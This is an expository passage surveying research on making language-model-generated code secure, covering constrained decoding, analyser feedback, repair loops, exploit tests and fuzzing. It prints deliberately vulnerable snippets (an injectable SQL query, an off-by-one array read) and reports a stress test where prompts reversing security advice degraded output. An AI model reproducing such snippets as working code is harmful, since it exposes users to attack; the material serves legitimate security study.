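Fu and colleagues saw the effect of position in a second experiment, with MuCoLa. This method starts with a full-length draft and repeatedly adjusts all its tokens, using gradients, until the text is probable and contains the required phrases. It had worked well for ordinary sentences, where a required word such as "book" can go almost anywhere. With StarCoder2-3B, it had the highest security rate of any method, at 80.2%, but only 46.1% of its programs worked, compared with 70.8% under constrained beam sampling. Its joint rate was 39.6%, against 59.6%. Fu and colleagues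 give three causes. MuCoLa could put a phrase in the wrong position, such as a null check after the value had been used. It also had trouble with phrases of many tokens and confused similar punctuation marks such as `[` and `(`. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the loss came from position alone.

Forbidden phrases fail when the same fault has another spelling. For the unsubscribe task, the list forbids `+ email`, `format(email)`, `% email` and `'%s'`. This excludes version A, but the same query can be built with an f-string:

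```python
cursor.execute(f"DELETE FROM users WHERE id = ? AND email = '{email}'", (uid,))
```

This line contains none of the forbidden phrases but allows the same attack. If the list also included f-strings, the model could still join text in other ways or copy `email` into a variable with a different name. For a task that unpacks an archive, the list forbids `extractall`, but a loop that calls `extract` for each file can do the same damage. A grammar that permits only parameterized queries avoids this problem because it lists what is allowed.

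A list of banned words can also forbid too much. To prevent a program from using memory after freeing it, Fu and colleagues banned the word `buffer`. This blocks harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, and it works only if the variable has that name.

Forbidding tokens cannot prevent a flaw that consists of missing code. Version E of the unsubscribe function lacks the condition on `id`, but every token it contains is harmless. Requiring a phrase can help if somebody anticipates the omission, but a requirement for `id = ?` would still accept a query that ends in `WHERE email = ? OR id = ?`. That query deletes the submitted address, no matter who owns it, and the visitor's own entry.

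### Repeating the tests with other tools

Later studies have tested several of these methods on larger benchmarks and with more scanners. Besides SVEN and CodeGuard+, they usually include SafeCoder, which fine-tunes a model on secure and insecure programs, and PromSec. PromSec scans a generated program, repairs it with a second model, derives a new prompt from the repaired code, and repeats the process until the scanner reports no more issues.

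*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) applied all four methods to two Python benchmarks with more than 1,000 tasks each. Most of the methods reduced the number of working programs. CodeGuard+ made no statistically significant difference to the joint rate for three of five open models on the first benchmark, or for any of them on the second. One possible reason is that Fu and colleagues had chosen their phrases by hand for 91 tasks, which is hardly feasible for thousands.

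Dai and colleagues then looked at programs by DeepSeek-Coder that had worked until one of the methods made them "secure" but broken. In most cases, the method had simply removed the code that could contain a vulnerability:

| Method | Cases examined | Removed the relevant code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVEN | 69 | 75% |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 68% |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% |

One task was to create a number of text files in a given folder. The original program worked but did not check the folder's name, so an attacker could have made it write elsewhere. With CodeGuard+, little more than the imports and the function's first line remained, so the scanners flagged nothing.

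The methods also made some secure programs insecure, on average 4.1% of them on one benchmark and 6.9% on the other. In one example, a program written with CodeGuard+ to copy a spreadsheet used an f-string to insert both file names into a shell command, so anyone who controls a file name can run their own commands.

The scanners also make errors. On the first benchmark, CodeQL accepted nearly all programs, including those from the unmodified models, while the analysers Bearer and Bandit gave scores about 25% lower for most models. Dai and colleagues checked 44 of SVEN's programs by hand and found that each of the three analysers had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Two language models used as judges raised false alarms in nearly half the cases.

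An analyser can estimate the overall share of secure programs accurately and still misjudge many individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 generated programs by hand and judged 61% secure. The analyser Semgrep judged 60% secure, but its verdicts on individual programs matched theirs only 65% of the time. CodeQL judged 80% secure and matched their verdicts 61% of the time. Fu and colleagues used CodeQL and one other analyser to calculate their joint rates, so the errors in those rates may be larger than the gains they measure. The comparison between two decoders is less affected by these errors than the absolute rates are.

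Unit tests that also try to exploit the program are stricter. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, used such tests on 67 Python tasks:

| Method | CodeQL: secure | Tests: secure and working | Tests: does not run correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

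Tessa and colleagues conclude that CodeQL overestimates security by a factor of 7 to 21. This criticism is harsh, because CodeQL is not meant to check whether a program works, and much of the gap comes from programs that don't work. The comparison also leaves out the unmodified models. SVEN and SafeCoder ran on small models that are now several years old, and these might have scored just as badly without security training.

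The same study shows how easily a prompt can override a preference. When Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in code comments, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", PromSec's share of secure and working programs fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, and SVEN's fell from 5.8% to 1.3%. Yet the share of PromSec's programs that CodeQL rated secure rose to 99.4%. Even without instructions to weaken security, rephrasing the comments as a beginner's questions lowered SVEN's security rate by 9 points on its own benchmark.

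In a position paper, *The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (2026), Tessa and colleagues extend the criticism to the whole field. They argue that researchers test with cooperative prompts, measure security and function separately, trust static analysers too much and use benchmarks that do not allow comparisons. They also suspect that some test tasks were in the models' training data. In one of their examples, a program generated by SVEN decodes a visitor's login token with Python's `pickle` module, which can run code hidden in the data. Bandit flags the program, but CodeQL reports nothing because it stops tracing the visitor's input inside an error-handling block.

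The paper also claims that token-level decoding cannot verify semantic properties. This is true of phrase lists but not in general, since decoders such as AGDecode and ChopChop enforce some semantic properties.

A broader review of security research with language models, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz et al., 2025), found at least one common methodological pitfall in every paper. Papers on secure code generation had comparatively few, with an average of 18% of the pitfalls present. However, the pitfalls include problems such as poisoned training data and unclear model versions, so a low average does not resolve the complaint about separate measurements.

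### Constraints on a whole draft

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues that if one probabilistic model writes code and another searches it for flaws, some rare vulnerabilities will remain, and an attacker with a better model or more patience can find them. A search that finds no flaws is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe, and code that withstands today's attacks may fall to next year's models. Formal proofs would be stronger evidence, but they often require a person to confirm what the program should do, and Livshits doubts that developers who accept every suggestion will check this carefully.

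Livshits therefore wants hard constraints during generation, such as requiring a bounds check for every array access and cleaning all text that goes into a web page. These rules are hard to enforce when decoding left to right, because code that hasn't been generated yet may still clean the input. Diffusion models could avoid this problem. They start with a sequence of blanks and fill them in over many steps, predicting the whole program at each step, so a checker can examine a complete draft before the model commits to it.

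The proposal also relies on security fixes being small and local. According to Livshits, most stay within a single function, and most of those in PatchDB, a collection of real security patches, are only one or two lines long. The unsubscribe function fits this description, since changing one line turns version A or E into version B. But even when a fix is local, finding the fault may require information from outside the function. In version E, the fault is visible only to someone who knows who may delete which address.

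Livshits reports no experiments, but Shao, Cardei and colleagues (2026) built a similar system in *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models*. At several points during generation, a static analyser examines the current draft. If it finds a vulnerability, it reports the location, a repair hint and whether the code needs replacing or is missing something. The system then blanks out the faulty tokens or inserts new blanks nearby, adds the hint to the prompt and fills the blanks during the remaining steps. If a null check comes after the value is used, the system could insert blanks before that use, which a left-to-right decoder cannot do once it has written the line.

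They tested this with the diffusion model Dream-Coder-7B on two security benchmarks. They compared it with the left-to-right model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which either wrote each program once or revised it after receiving the analyser's feedback.

| | CWEval: secure | CWEval: joint | LLMSecEval+: secure | LLMSecEval+: joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion model | 18.5% | 12.0% | 54.7% | 14.7% |
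| With constraints | 41.7% | 34.3% | 80.7% | 24.7% |
| Left-to-right model | 24.1% | 21.3% | 55.3% | 21.3% |
| With feedback | 47.2% | 39.8% | 64.7% | 26.0% |

The joint rate nearly tripled on CWEval, and the analyser increased average running time by at most about 6%. The results also support the claim that fixes are local. The constrained diffusion model typically changed 12 tokens per correction on CWEval and 32 on LLMSecEval+, while the left-to-right model rewrote the entire program and changed about 100.

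On LLMSecEval+, however, 80.7% of the programs passed the security check but only 24.7% passed both checks, so 56% were secure but did not work. Fu and colleagues found the same gap with SVEN. The left-to-right model with feedback still had the highest rate of programs passing both checks on both benchmarks, partly because it wrote more working programs to begin with.

These constraints are not hard in Livshits's sense either. If the analyser misses a flaw, the system leaves it in place. When the system blanks out code, the model may fill the gap with another vulnerable version. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on what the analyser can detect.

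For functional correctness, a small model replaced the analyser and predicted from a draft whether the finished program would pass its tests. The system reopens the tokens that contribute most to a predicted failure. This raised Dream-Coder's pass@1 from 34.1% to 65.2% on a C++ version of HumanEval and from 27.7% to 59.2% on a C++ version of MBPP. The gains depend on a good predictor, since with an untrained one pass@1 fell below that of the unassisted model.

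The comparison also included a hard constraint, a grammar enforced throughout the diffusion process. Across three models and two benchmarks, it raised pass@1 in three cases and lowered it in three, never by more than four points. The study did not test a hard security rule. A rule such as "check the index before every array access" is precise and could suit a diffusion model well. But to exclude version E, someone would first have to tell the system that visitors may delete only their own address.

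## Experiments with compiler and static analysis feedback

In Shao and colleagues' diffusion system, the analyser supplied a hint about each fault, and the model could go back and change the faulty code. A left-to-right decoder with a token mask gets no such hints and cannot revise earlier code. With feedback, the model receives a plain-text message, such as a compiler error, and can rewrite what it generated earlier. It may still fail to act on the message or misinterpret it, so any guarantee comes from running the check again on the final program.

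### Autocomplete as a mask

An early system, described in *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context* (Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues, 2023), used static analysis during generation but still worked as a mask. It adapted autocomplete from code editors. When a programmer types a full stop after an object, the editor lists the object's fields and methods, even those defined in a different file. That file is often missing from a language model's input. In one Java example, two models continued `ServerNode.Builder.newServerNode().` with the names `host` and `port`, neither of which exists for this type of object.

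The system waits until the code generated so far ends in a dot that must be followed by a name. It then gets the valid names from the static analyser and masks every token that does not fit one of them. As the model writes the name, the system removes the candidates that no longer match. Once the name is complete, the system waits for the next such dot.

For SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the mask raised the chance of at least one of six attempts compiling from 60.0% to 73.0%. OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003 reached 62.7% without the mask. But SantaCoder's overlap with the original method, counted in tokens up to the first difference, rose only from 32.1% to 34.3%. The mask ensures that the name exists, but the model still has to pick the right one. The model also cannot go back if it chose the wrong object, and the system abandons the attempt when the analyser finds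 no valid name.

### Completing a program for the compiler

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give the model an explanation and let it revise. Their system, which completes unfinished Rust programs with placeholders, calls the step that does this a "sealor". Suppose the model has written the first two lines of the earlier example and then `let urgent = header.`, which uses text that the second line has invalidated. The sealor

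1. keeps all finished statements unchanged;
2. reduces the unfinished statement to the part that no continuation can change, in this case the use of `header`;
3. adds a placeholder for the function's result and closes the open brackets.

The end of the function then looks like this:

```rust
    let header = &message[..8];
    message.drain(..8);
    &header;
    hole()
}
```

Here `hole` is an ordinary Rust function whose declared return type adapts to the context. It would crash if run, but the compiler only checks it. The compiler rejects this program because of the conflict over `header`. The system then maps the error message back to the model's text, without ever showing the model the placeholder.

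Some apparent errors in unfinished code can disappear once the model writes more. For example, a loop body may move a value out of a variable, which Rust forbids if the next iteration needs that value, but the model may be about to assign a new one. The sealor therefore ends an unfinished loop body with code that stops the program, so that the compiler rules out a second iteration. The system also delays errors about missing functions until the file is finished, because the model may define them later.

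These choices favour completeness over soundness. A mask needs soundness because the decoder cannot back out of a dead end. With feedback, a missed error does little harm because the compiler will find it in the finished program, but a false rejection makes the model discard good code.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Lean that their method never rejects a completable prefix of Featherweight Rust, a small model language with Rust's borrowing rules but no branches or loops. The check is also sound right after a finished statement. For real Rust, they give only informal arguments for each feature. The proofs cover only whether the check accepts or rejects a prefix, not whether its error message describes a real fault in the unfinished program.

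### The gain from earlier errors

The experiment used seven models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex. One task was to translate C libraries into Rust. The other was to write small utilities with libraries whose interfaces had recently changed. Both kinds of feedback had the same limit of 15 or 20 rounds, depending on the task, and up to ten of these could be early restarts. The following averages over models and tasks combine the compilation and test results of Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues; the middle row is what remains:

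| | No feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback during and after writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not compile | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Compiles but fails tests | 7.7% | 19.8% | 23.9% |
| Passes tests | 26.4% | 59.5% | 63.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary feedback given after the program was written. Giving feedback earlier made another 7.6% of programs compile, but raised the share that passed the tests by only 3.5 percentage points. In TypeScript, type masks also improved compilation more than test results.

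The average covers large differences between models. With the changed libraries, GLM 5.2's pass rate rose from 53.3% to 71.7%, while the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, fell from 48.3% to 41.7%. Weaker models often repeated the same faulty prefix after the error message.

Early messages are also shorter, because one mistake can cause many later errors. They contained 5.5 diagnostics on average, compared with 13.8 for finished files. In a replay of faulty files, the system reported half of the errors within three lines of their source, whereas a check at the end of the file had a median delay of 89 lines. The longest delays mostly involved undefined names, which the system has to allow until the file ends. Stopping early also saved time, as the combined method added 135 seconds per program on average, compared with 233 for feedback after writing.

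### What static analysers look for

A program has to change if the Rust compiler rejects it, but a security analyser's report, called an alert, is closer to an educated guess. Some analysers use pattern rules, which describe suspicious code. A simple rule might look for a plus sign inside a call to `cursor.execute`. Bandit applies such rules to a program's syntax tree, and Semgrep's rules resemble the source code they match.

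Taint analysis instead marks all data from outside the program, such as the result of `request.args.get`, as tainted and tracks it through assignments and function calls. It raises an alert if tainted data reaches a dangerous place, such as the text of a database query, without passing through a function known to make it safe. CodeQL can do this across a whole program.

The simple plus-sign rule and a taint analysis would judge variations on the unsubscribe function as follows:

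| Code | Pattern rule | Taint analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version A: joins the visitor's text to the query | alert | alert |
| The same, but an earlier line builds the query | misses the flaw | alert |
| Joins two fixed strings | false alarm | no alert |
| Joins text that the project's own function has made safe | false alarm | false alarm, unless it knows the function |
| Version E: deletes anyone's address | misses the flaw | misses the flaw |

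Version E passes both because it handles the visitor's text correctly and its only flaw is a missing authorization check. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, write that pattern rules cannot detect missing authorization checks, errors in business logic, or flaws that depend on run-time conditions. They add that taint analysers rely on fixed lists of entry points and dangerous places, which do not fit every application and so cause both false alarms and missed flaws.

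### Rolling back at an alert

Earlier systems put an analyser into a repair loop with several steps between the alert and the model, which makes it hard to tell what the alert itself contributes. PromSec uses Bandit only to score each new version, without passing the alerts to the model. In FDSP, the model receives Bandit's report, generates several possible fixes and works through them until Bandit reports no issues.

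Lunghi and colleagues pass the alert on directly, while the model is still writing. Their system runs Semgrep after each new line, provided that the code so far parses. When Semgrep raises an alert, the system stops the model, deletes the flagged code and adds the alert to the model's input in one of two ways:

- **Comment.** The model has instructions to announce each block of code in a comment. The system goes back to the last such comment before the flagged line and adds another, which begins "I will avoid this issue" and contains Semgrep's message.
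- **Steering.** The system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert to the end of the prompt with a recommendation for fixing it. The prompt also says that the task takes priority if the two conflict.

If the same alert returns, Steering deletes the whole program, because an early decision can keep causing the alert. For example, a model that has imported a package tends to use it.

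The study compares both methods with PromSec, FDSP and Self-Refine, in which the model criticizes and revises its own program without any analyser. It uses Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The three Python benchmarks judge security independently of the guiding analysers:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Judge of security | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | security tests | rare |
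| BaxBench | 84 | exploits against a running server | the most common one contradicts the task |
| RiskyPy | 73 | a language model | on most programs |

A language model is the weakest of these checks, so Lunghi and colleagues compared its labels with those of two software engineers, who both labelled the same 50 programs. The engineers agreed on only 33, and the model's label matched theirs on 28 of those.

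### Most insecure programs raise no alert

Feedback can help only with flaws that the analyser reports. On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs. Even a model that fixed every reported flaw would leave more than 94% of them insecure.

On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but they also flagged most of the secure ones, and RiskyPy's designers had chosen tasks on which analysers raise alerts. With DeepSeek, 47.6% of the flagged working programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs, so an alert was almost no help in telling whether a program was insecure. On BaxBench, DeepSeek's flagged programs were slightly less likely to be exploitable than its working programs in general, at 38.6% against 41.0%.

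### One model benefits

The clearest gains came from DeepSeek on RiskyPy. "Cost" is the number of output tokens relative to the model without guidance:

| Method | Works | Secure | Joint rate | Works without alerts | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1 |
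| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |

Steering raised the joint rate by 12 points, although fewer programs worked. Self-Refine came within a point of this without an analyser, so having the model reconsider its code with security in mind may account for much of the gain. Steering's main advantage is using less than a tenth of Self-Refine's tokens. It saves less time, because Semgrep runs after every line. Steering took 9.6 times as long as DeepSeek alone, and FDSP took 8 times as long.

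The alerts may not explain all of Steering's gain, because Steering also uses recommendations that another model, GPT-5.2, wrote in advance, one for each rule. Comment, which adds only Semgrep's message, lowered the joint rate. But the two methods differ in other ways too, so this comparison does not show how much the recommendations contributed.

Neither Qwen model improved significantly with any method. On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of Qwen2.5-72B's programs that were secure from 42.0% to 56.6%, but the share that worked fell from 82.6% to 62.6%, and the share that were both secure and working fell from 34.7% to 30.6%.

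The results for individual rules suggest why. One rule asks for a safer library for reading XML files, which usually means swapping one component for another, and Qwen2.5-72B fixed slightly more of these programs than it broke. Another rule warns about `eval`, which runs text as code. A calculator program that relies on `eval` needs a new way to work out its expressions. DeepSeek produced a working and secure program in 21 of 33 cases with this alert and never broke a working program. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23 programs. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as badly, so size alone did not help within this family. The Qwen models are also older than DeepSeek, and the study cannot separate age from ability.

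### When the alert contradicts the task

BaxBench requires each server to listen on the address `0.0.0.0`, which makes it reachable from outside its container. Semgrep warns against this setting. In 83 cases, the alert interrupted a model that had written a working program without guidance. In 79 of those cases, the model removed the required address, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first.

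A server that listens only to its own machine is safe from outside attackers because nobody outside, including legitimate users, can reach it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's programs vulnerable to an exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share of working programs also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. FDSP left only 2.4% of the programs working.

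Human developers tend to ignore tools that raise too many false alarms, which at least leaves their code intact. Models sometimes ignore false alarms too, but not reliably. A different rule warns about requests to web addresses that the user supplies. Many RiskyPy tasks call for such requests, and DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of those cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that contradict the task before the model sees them. They also suggest letting the model contest an alert, so that it must either fix the code or justify it from the specification. They did not test this, and it would depend on the same judgement that failed in the 79 cases.

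### Fewer alerts are not more security

Using an analyser both to guide a model and to grade it makes the guidance look better than it is. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues compared four kinds of analyser guidance (Comment, Steering, and FDSP with either Bandit or Semgrep) with no guidance, for each of the three models. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, by 12 to 48 percentage points. When an independent judge assessed the programs instead, the share that both worked and passed rose significantly in only two comparisons, FDSP and Steering, both with DeepSeek.

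With only 73 tasks, the study could have missed small improvements, but the joint rate fell in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The two measures diverged widely for Comment with DeepSeek, where the share of working programs without alerts more than doubled, from 10.0% to 22.4%, while the share of working and secure programs fell from 52.5% to 45.7%.

One reason is that many alerts were false alarms, and removing a false alarm does not make a program safer. In other cases, the model rewrote the flagged line but left a flaw, either the original one in a form the rule no longer matched or a different one that no rule covered. Such a program is arguably worse than before, because the next scan will not flag the flaw.

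### Repairing finished programs

The same caution applies to studies of repair after generation. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models Python tasks that were each likely to produce a particular security weakness. They scanned the programs with CodeQL and gave the models either its raw report or an explanation by GPT-4o with advice on how to fix the code. All the models improved, GPT-4o the most. The share of GPT-4o's programs with the targeted weakness fell from 25.6% to 9.9% on the SecurityEval benchmark. Explanations helped more than raw reports on two of three benchmarks, especially with models that follow instructions well.

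Because CodeQL supplied both the feedback and the grades, these gains may be overstated in the same way. The two security rates also don't measure whether the repaired programs still work. A repair can also miss flaws other than the targeted one. On SecurityEval, 41.3% of GPT-4o's first programs had at least one weakness, many more than had the targeted weakness.

Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, ran functional tests and working exploits again after every repair. The programs were versions of a course website that ChatGPT had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. A model, not a static analyser, looked for vulnerabilities, described them and wrote the repairs, with up to four attempts. A repair counted only if the site passed its functional tests and the exploits failed:

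| What the model repaired | Cases | Success at first attempt | Success within four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole website | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| One group of features | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| One file (ChatGPT-5) | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| One file (GLM-5) | 20 | 18 | 20 |

Cheng concludes that narrower repairs are more reliable. This is plausible, but the single-file tasks were also easier because the model received the exploit and a description of the vulnerability. The numbers are small, and one of the two whole-website successes is doubtful because Cheng's results list errors in its exploit tests.

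All the websites had passed their functional tests before the repairs, so any later failure was a new fault. In the PHP version's quiz features, the first repair stopped every exploit, but the features then failed all their functional tests, and three more attempts did not help. Judged by exploits alone, this repair would have looked successful, as would the unreachable BaxBench servers. In a milder case, a Python file revealed quiz answers to students. The first repair closed the leak but made a fifth of the functional tests fail, and the second fixed both problems.

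Sixteen of the 23 vulnerabilities in the complete websites were access control failures, such as letting one student edit another's post. Version E of the unsubscribe function has the same kind of flaw. Cheng's exploit tests can catch such flaws because each test attempts a specific forbidden action. But they cover only the vulnerabilities on Cheng's list, so a repair that introduced a different one could still count as a success.

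## Experiments with tests, exploits and fuzzing

Cheng's exploit tests could catch broken access control because each one attempted a forbidden action and checked the result. A static analyser infers from the text what a program might do, whereas a test runs the program on a chosen input and records what it does. Three tests are enough to tell the five versions of the unsubscribe function apart. In each one, a visitor signs in as user 1 and submits some text:

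| Version | Own address: row gone? | `' OR '1'='1`: all rows still there? | User 2's address: row still there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: joins strings | pass | fail | pass |
| B: correct | pass | pass | pass |
| C: deletes nothing | fail | pass | pass |
| D: missing parenthesis | fail | fail | fail |
| E: deletes anyone's address | pass | pass | fail |

The last test exposes the missing condition on `id`, which neither pattern rules nor taint analysis can see.

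A run also involves things the code's text leaves out, such as the database, the installed libraries and the server's settings. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) describes a generated web application that failed because the machine lacked the hashing library it relied on. But each run covers only one input, whereas a proof can cover all of them. A single run also cannot show a hyperproperty such as noninterference.

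### Selection and repair

The simplest way to use tests is to generate several programs and keep one that passes. With a pass@1 of 40% and independent attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five programs is correct. This only helps if the tests can distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, and users rarely have complete tests in advance. So CodeT has the model write tests as well as programs. It ranks programs higher if they pass many of these tests and agree with many of the other programs.

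A failed test can also guide a repair. LDB runs the faulty program, records the values of its variables after each block of code and shows them to the model. Another system, SFS, uses test results to search through many variations of a program.

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, compared all three on top of GPT-3.5-Turbo. They judged the programs by new tests, which they had generated automatically from correct reference solutions. These are the shares of programs that failed:

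| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 49.6% | 29.4% |
| CodeT (selection) | 50.2% | 30.8% |
| LDB (repair) | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| SFS (search) | 48.6% | 27.4% |

Selection did not help here, and repair prevented four or five failures per hundred programs. The improvement from repair is uncertain because the results varied by 3 to 7 points between random choices of test tasks. One possible reason for CodeT's result is that a model that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in its programs and its tests.

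GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and current coding agents run tests and repair their code without a special system. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5.1 had to rebuild a 300-line method that removes dangerous markup from web text. It wrote a section, ran the 34 functional tests, fixed what failed and repeated. The original method cleaned the text before converting unusual characters, so the conversion could turn harmless characters back into a script. Fable 5.1 avoided this flaw by converting the characters first.

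An agent's own tests can also miss such a flaw. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model Kimi-K3 rebuilt a Java class that imports archives. The model wrote 27 checks, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and ended with 33 checks. Its class passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests because it read uploaded files with a default setting that lets a file determine which kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used the safe setting.

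### Steering and training

Execution can also guide a model while it is still writing. A prefix often cannot run, but the model can finish it provisionally, and the result can be run to score the prefix. Each such trial is called a roll-out. In Monte Carlo tree search, which is among the methods in Princis and colleagues' system, a prefix's score depends on how often the search has visited it and how often its completions violated no constraint. If 1 of 10 roll-outs from one prefix passes the tests and 6 of 10 from another do, the search spends most of its remaining attempts on the second.

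The share of successful roll-outs estimates the quantity $h$ from exact conditioning, with "passes the tests" in place of "is valid". Each roll-out requires generating a complete program and running it. Princis and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy for six small open models on Python, SQL and Rust tasks, although their system also uses syntax and style constraints alongside execution.

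Training can use the same test results to change the model itself. Jeong and colleagues name DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI system for programming contests as models that learned from execution feedback in this way. DeepSeek's method generates a group of programs for one task and gives each a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if it passes all tests and 0 if it does not. It then computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

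where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of programs with a positive $A_i$ likelier and those of the others less likely. If 2 of 8 programs pass, they get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the group has nothing to teach.

Such a reward reflects only what its tests check. If they check only whether a visitor can delete their own address, versions A, B and E of the unsubscribe function all earn 1, so the reward does not favor B. Wu and colleagues suspect that training agents to pass tests is one cause of the gap they measured between working code and secure code, but they did not test this.

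### Live exploits

Testing security by execution means attacking the running program. In *BaxBench* (2025), which Lunghi and colleagues used to judge analyser feedback, a model writes the complete backend of a web application. The benchmark has 392 tasks, made up of 28 scenarios in each of 14 frameworks. It starts each application in a container, sends it ordinary requests to test its functions, and then runs exploits that security experts wrote for the scenario. The exploits work through the application's web interface, so the same exploit can attack programs in six languages.

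A successful exploit shows that a program has a flaw, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the program is secure, since another attack might work. The share of programs that withstand the exploits is therefore an upper limit on the share that are secure.

When BaxBench appeared in early 2025, the best model wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks, and on average exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. In October 2026, the leaderboard listed these results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Farinha quotes:

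| Prompt | Works | Works and withstands exploits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| "Follow security best practices" | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| Names the weaknesses under test | 80.9% | 68.6% |

Without a reminder, 35% of the working programs were still open to attack. Even the prompt in the last row left about one in seven working programs open to attack, and that prompt is unrealistic because a developer would have to foresee every weakness that the exploits target. Farinha also ran the newer Claude Opus 4.7 as a coding agent on all 28 scenarios in two Python frameworks. With one framework, 23 programs worked and 16 of those withstood the exploits. With the other, 24 worked and 18 of those withstood the exploits. Both models are less capable than the best models of December 2026.

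These rates also depend on how inventive the exploits are. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write exploits in place of the experts. For path traversal, in which an attacker reads files outside the permitted folder, an exploit can plant a random code in such a file and check whether the server reveals it. To check an exploit, the system makes two programs, one with the flaw and one without. The model creates the second program from a description of the flaw, without seeing how the exploit works. The system accepts the exploit only if it succeeds against the flawed program and fails against the other.

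On BaxBench's scenarios, the generated tests and exploits matched or outperformed those written by experts, so the published security rates are too high. Creating a new scenario takes under two hours and costs less than four dollars, and a person then needs about 15 minutes to check it.

### Memory errors and fuzzing

Some faults leave no visible trace when they occur. The following C function should return the array element at a given index, or −1 if there is no such element:

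```c
int get(const int *a, int size, int i) {
    if (i >= 0 && i <= size) return a[i];
    return -1;
}
```

Suppose the tests use an array of five numbers and try the indexes 0, 4, −1 and 100. All four give the right answer. But at index 5 the function reads the memory just after the array, because the condition should be `i < size`. An ordinary run returns whatever number is there, which may look plausible.

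AddressSanitizer, a widely used memory-error detector, detects this fault. It adds a check before every memory access and surrounds each array with a forbidden zone. When the program reads index 5, the check stops it and reports the line. The tool also keeps freed memory off limits for a while, so it can catch a program that uses memory after freeing it. The checks make a program roughly twice as slow. They can miss an index so large that it jumps over the forbidden zone into another array, and they find nothing on lines that don't run.

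Someone still has to try index 5, and a fuzzer can automate the search. It changes inputs at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. A purely random 32-bit index would be 5 about once in four billion attempts. Keeping inputs that reach new code does not help either, because index 5 takes the same branch as index 4. Many fuzzers therefore also record the numbers a program compares and try them as inputs, which would soon lead to `i = size`.

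A detector clearly signals memory errors to the fuzzer, but most wrong results don't cause a crash. Finding them requires a correct output to compare against. Jeong and colleagues ran a fuzzer on the reference solution of each programming exercise, recorded at least 600 inputs with their outputs, and used these to test generated programs. This method works only where a correct program already exists.

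### Security tests in real projects

Benchmarks have moved from single functions to repositories and agents since 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code. Wu and colleagues built one such benchmark, LSCBench, from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability yields three tasks for the agent: filling in the functions that contained the flaw, rewriting the whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project from a specification. The specification describes what the code should do but never mentions security.

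The tests are hidden and run the finished program. Wu and colleagues checked them on the project's history. The functional tests had to pass on both the vulnerable and the fixed code, and the security tests had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code.

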